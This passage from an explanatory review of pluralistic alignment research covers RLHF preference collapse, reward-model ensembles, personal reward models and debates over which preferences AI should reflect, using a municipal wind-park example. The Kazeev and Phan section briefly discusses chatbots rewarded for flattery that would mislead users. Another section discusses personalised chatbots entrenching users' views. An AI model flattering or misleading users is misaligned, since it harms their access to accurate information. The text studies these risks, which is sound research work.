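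The model that Americans chose most often was their favourite in only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, usually against three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect a single model to satisfy everyone. The 45% is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may well be true, because even if everybody had identical tastes, a model that was best on average would sometimes write a worse answer than its rivals.

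PRISM also contains conflicts within individuals. How important people rated qualities such as creativity or factuality in the survey was only weakly related to how important they rated them when explaining their choices. Kirk and colleagues kept both sets of answers, so anyone who trains a model on the data has to decide which to believe. Because participants chose their own topics, the dataset can't easily show whether they would have given the same answer twice.

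### How training narrows the answers

Preference collapse means that training amplifies the majority's view and reduces the variety of a model's answers. The formula for RLHF in the last section shows how it happens. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model already matches them by writing A 60% of the time. The fitted reward gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, so training multiplies the odds of A by

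$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{\beta}$$

The model writes A 69% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99% of the time with $\beta = 10$, although 40% of people prefer B.

Sorensen and colleagues found signs of this in several early models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from international surveys and measured how far the answers were from those of people in various countries, where a distance of 0 means identical. For the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the distance from Americans rose from 0.36 before alignment training to 0.52 after it, compared with 0.26 between Americans and Japanese people. Nearly all the models they tested moved away from the human answers, though GPT-3 moved only slightly on the survey questions. A less varied model isn't always worse, since people don't want a range of answers to a factual question, but people did disagree on these questions.

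The narrowing also affects the data for training the next model, because people can only choose among the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India everyday requests with four possible responses. For instance, someone struggling with a loss might prefer a response that draws on their faith or a secular one. Within every country, people's choices varied widely on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression.

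Twenty-one language models answered the same requests in English, and almost all their answers were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people had preferences in the region that the models covered. The other 59% didn't necessarily dislike the models' answers, and the figure relies on an AI judge that was 80–91% accurate. When a model wrote four responses to the same request, an average of only 15% of these sets included a traditional response. Training on sets without a traditional response can't teach a model that many people would have preferred one.

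Asking a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised that figure to 60%. This worked better than collecting responses from 21 models separately, because the models could express other values but didn't by default. Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

### Can one answer satisfy both sides?

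A newer test measures whether opponents approve of the same answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate responses on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. They call a response neutral if both sides approve of it equally and no other response would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's.

Five models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave their usual responses to 200 questions based on Reddit posts. For each question, GPT 5.4 also wrote a response supporting each side and a balanced response with a short paragraph for each side. The balanced responses met the definition most often. The two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average, and people's approval of them was less than 10% below their approval of responses that took their own side. The usual responses of every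 model except Grok pleased liberals more than conservatives.

About 19 people rated each response, so the result for any single response is rough, but the averages cover hundreds of responses. These averages suggest that a chatbot could describe both sides of the wind park argument without annoying many residents. However, a response that covers two sides can still leave out a third position, such as a smaller park. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes OvertonBench, which tests for such omissions more directly by measuring how many of the viewpoints people hold appear in a response.

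### An ensemble that disagrees as often as people do

One way to preserve disagreement is to train a separate reward model for each group, such as older and younger residents. This requires enough data from every group, and people who share an age, religion and income can still disagree sharply about turbines. Pooling a group's answers makes one resident's contradictions look like disagreement between members. Developers can also form groups from people's answers, as researchers did with the Friesland survey.

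Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid groups altogether. They train several reward models and give each a weight, so that the weighted share of models preferring one response to another matches the share of people who do. Here is an example with three models:

| Comparison | Residents who agree | Model 1 (weight 0.4) | Model 2 (0.3) | Model 3 (0.3) | Ensemble |
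|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full park over smaller park | 40% | yes | no | no | 40% |
| Smaller park over no park | 70% | yes | yes | no | 70% |
| Full park over no park | 60% | yes | yes | no | 70% |

The error is the average squared gap between the residents' shares and the ensemble's:

$$\frac{0^2 + 0^2 + 0.1^2}{3} \approx 0.003$$

A single model that always sided with the majority would have gaps of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4, and an error of about 0.14.

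Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble can get its error below any level $\varepsilon$ with a number of models proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, however many people there are. They also prove that removing models with extreme views increases the error by only a limited amount. Finding a perfect ensemble can be computationally infeasible, so in practice they train one model, train the next on the errors that remain, and adjust the weights. On four datasets, two to four models were often enough to match people's votes better than any single model that always picks a side. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry model also predicts shares such as 60–40. The Bradley-Terry model loses the minority's view mainly when developers train a chatbot to maximise the score it assigns.

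A developer could train a chatbot on each reward model and then pursue any of the three aims, by showing all the chatbots' answers, letting the user pick a chatbot, or drawing one at random according to the weights. But a model may not represent the views of any real person. Suppose half the residents want the wind park and half want a new bypass. An ensemble in which one model supports both and the other opposes both would match these shares, even if everyone who wants the park opposes the bypass. A resident who picked either chatbot would then get a set of opinions that nobody in the municipality holds.

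The method assumes that each person has fixed preferences and ignores who gave which answer, so it treats a person's inconsistency as disagreement between people. Like the pooled votes discussed earlier, it can't distinguish a town where everybody wavers from one split into two firm camps.

### A reward model for each person

Personal reward models keep track of who said what. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses a method that first learns a few scoring functions from many people's comparisons and then describes each person by how much weight they give to each function:

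$$R_n(y) = \sum_{k} w_{nk}\, v_k(y)$$

Here $v_k(y)$ is the score that function $k$ gives to response $y$, and $w_{nk}$ is the weight that person $n$ gives to that function. If one function rewarded protecting the landscape and another rewarded low bills, a resident with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would usually get answers that favour the landscape. The learned functions may not have such clear meanings. For a new person, the method only has to estimate a new set of weights, and Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons were enough to do this.

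This method treats conflicting answers as noise. It fits the Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, so a person who keeps switching between two options gets weights that score both options about equally, whether they are indifferent, torn or have changed their mind. To allow for change across a population, Freedman proposes that developers periodically ask new people some of the old questions and learn weights for those people, while keeping the scoring functions fixed. This takes little effort, but it can't capture a consideration that didn't affect the original answers.

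### Filling in a group's values from their coherence

All these methods require many people's judgements. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) try to extract a group's values from what a language model has already learned about the group.

One method starts with a group, such as people in Turkey, and a list of survey questions with random answers. It changes the answers step by step, searching for the set in which a language model can best predict each answer from all the others. For instance, if the group supports a carbon tax, the model may predict that it supports wind power too. The final answers go into a chatbot's instructions as examples of what the group thinks.

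These examples worked about as well as real ones:

| Test | What the chatbot has to do | With inferred examples | With examples from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Predict a country's most common answer | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | Predict the most common answer among Democrats, Republicans or Independents | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | Predict which response a type of user prefers | 78.7% | 79.2% |
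| OvertonBench | Write an answer that represents a political group (rated by an AI judge) | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Mahbub and colleagues then altered some of the inferred answers to make them less coherent as a set, while keeping the same proportion correct. Scores on the two opinion surveys fell by about eight points, which is good evidence that the coherence of the examples matters as well as their accuracy. The method brought no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or American Independents, and it made predictions for Brazil worse.

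In the two opinion surveys, the "correct" answer is the group's most common one. A country that splits 51–49 in favor of wind power counts as supporting it, so a chatbot could get a perfect score while ignoring every minority. The method also removes people's real contradictions. If a resident wants wind power but opposes a carbon tax, and the language model gives that combination a low probability, the method tends to change one of the answers. That may be why it improved results so little for Independents, whose views are harder to predict from one another.

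For groups the language model knows little about, Mahbub and colleagues suggest asking people the questions whose inferred answers are least certain. This worked better than asking the same number of arbitrary questions. The similar attempt in Friesland had not helped, perhaps because it selected people instead of questions.

### When only one action is possible

A chatbot can describe four views of a wind park, but the municipality must either build it or leave the field empty. An AI agent that assigns a kidney or decides whether to remove a post from a website must also choose one action. Few residents would accept an action chosen at random, and Sorensen and colleagues agree that randomness is undesirable where a system's behaviour needs tight control.

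Freedman's answer is a form of virtual democracy, in which a jury of personal reward models votes on actions that an AI system proposes. Its new feature is that the jury can change as people's values do. In Freedman's tests with simulated people from different centuries, both the choice of jurors and the voting rule could substantially affect the result. A pluralistic system that has to act therefore still needs an aggregation rule, but the rule is visible, so people can object to it. In ordinary RLHF, a rule close to Borda is implicit in the training.

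### Entrenching what people already think

A personal model could also make people's views more rigid. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems help form the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. They cite psychological research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak at first. An undecided resident might tell her chatbot that she is slightly against the wind park, get answers that emphasise noise and spoiled views, and be firmly against it a month later. The chatbot would then look well aligned, because it would predict her answers better.

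That mechanism is plausible, but its effect has not been measured for personal reward models. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly to reduce the risk of echo chambers, but a user who can pick one chatbot out of four could still pick the one that agrees with her every time. A better precaution might be to give everyone a balanced answer first and take a side only on request. If the findings of Stray and colleagues hold more generally, this would reduce approval only slightly.

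### Preferences that perhaps shouldn't count

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that many human preferences don't deserve representation. People reward chatbots for agreeing with them, share false stories more readily than true ones, and in some places regard bribery as normal. A model that faithfully reflected these preferences would flatter and mislead its users and help them pay bribes.

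They want developers to train AI for competence, within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law, and to allow pluralism only inside those limits. The chatbot could then represent a resident who would give up cheap energy to protect the view. But it couldn't endorse a false claim about how much electricity turbines produce, however many residents believed it.

Sorensen and colleagues also limit the Overton window to reasonable answers and would forbid steering a model towards hate speech, so their disagreement with Kazeev and Phan is smaller than it sounds. Kazeev and Phan complain that the field treats such limits as secondary. They have a good point about accuracy, because outside evidence can often settle a factual question. The rule of law is more difficult, because some laws are unjust. Kazeev and Phan leave room for judgement even on honesty. For example, a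 chatbot may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a testimonial.

Their argument also depends on a kind of preference, because they defend the limits as what people want from AI when they reflect on it rather than what they reward in the moment. The PRISM survey gives this some support. Participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little disagreement, but were widely divided over whether a chatbot should share their values. Under this defence, however, someone still has to decide which of a person's conflicting preferences are the considered ones.

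### Negotiated norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), whose position Kazeev and Phan summarise, argue that AI systems should follow norms negotiated by everyone with a stake in them, instead of matching people's preferences. Residents, the council and the wind company might agree, for example, that the municipal chatbot must give the measured noise levels, explain both sides and never campaign. They could agree on this while still disagreeing about the park, and an undecided resident could take part without anyone estimating her utilities.

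Kazeev and Phan reply that people with bad values may negotiate norms that endorse those values. If most of the parties profit from bribes, they won't agree on a norm against helping with bribery. Excluding those parties in advance would require a standard that didn't come from the negotiation.

In practice, the parties may also fail to agree. They would then need a vote, a veto or a mediator, each of which gives some people more influence than others. Anthropic's public constitution was a step towards publicly chosen norms, but its participants voted without negotiating. A citizens' assembly comes closer to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want, though a company whose chatbot has users in every country would struggle to decide whom to invite.
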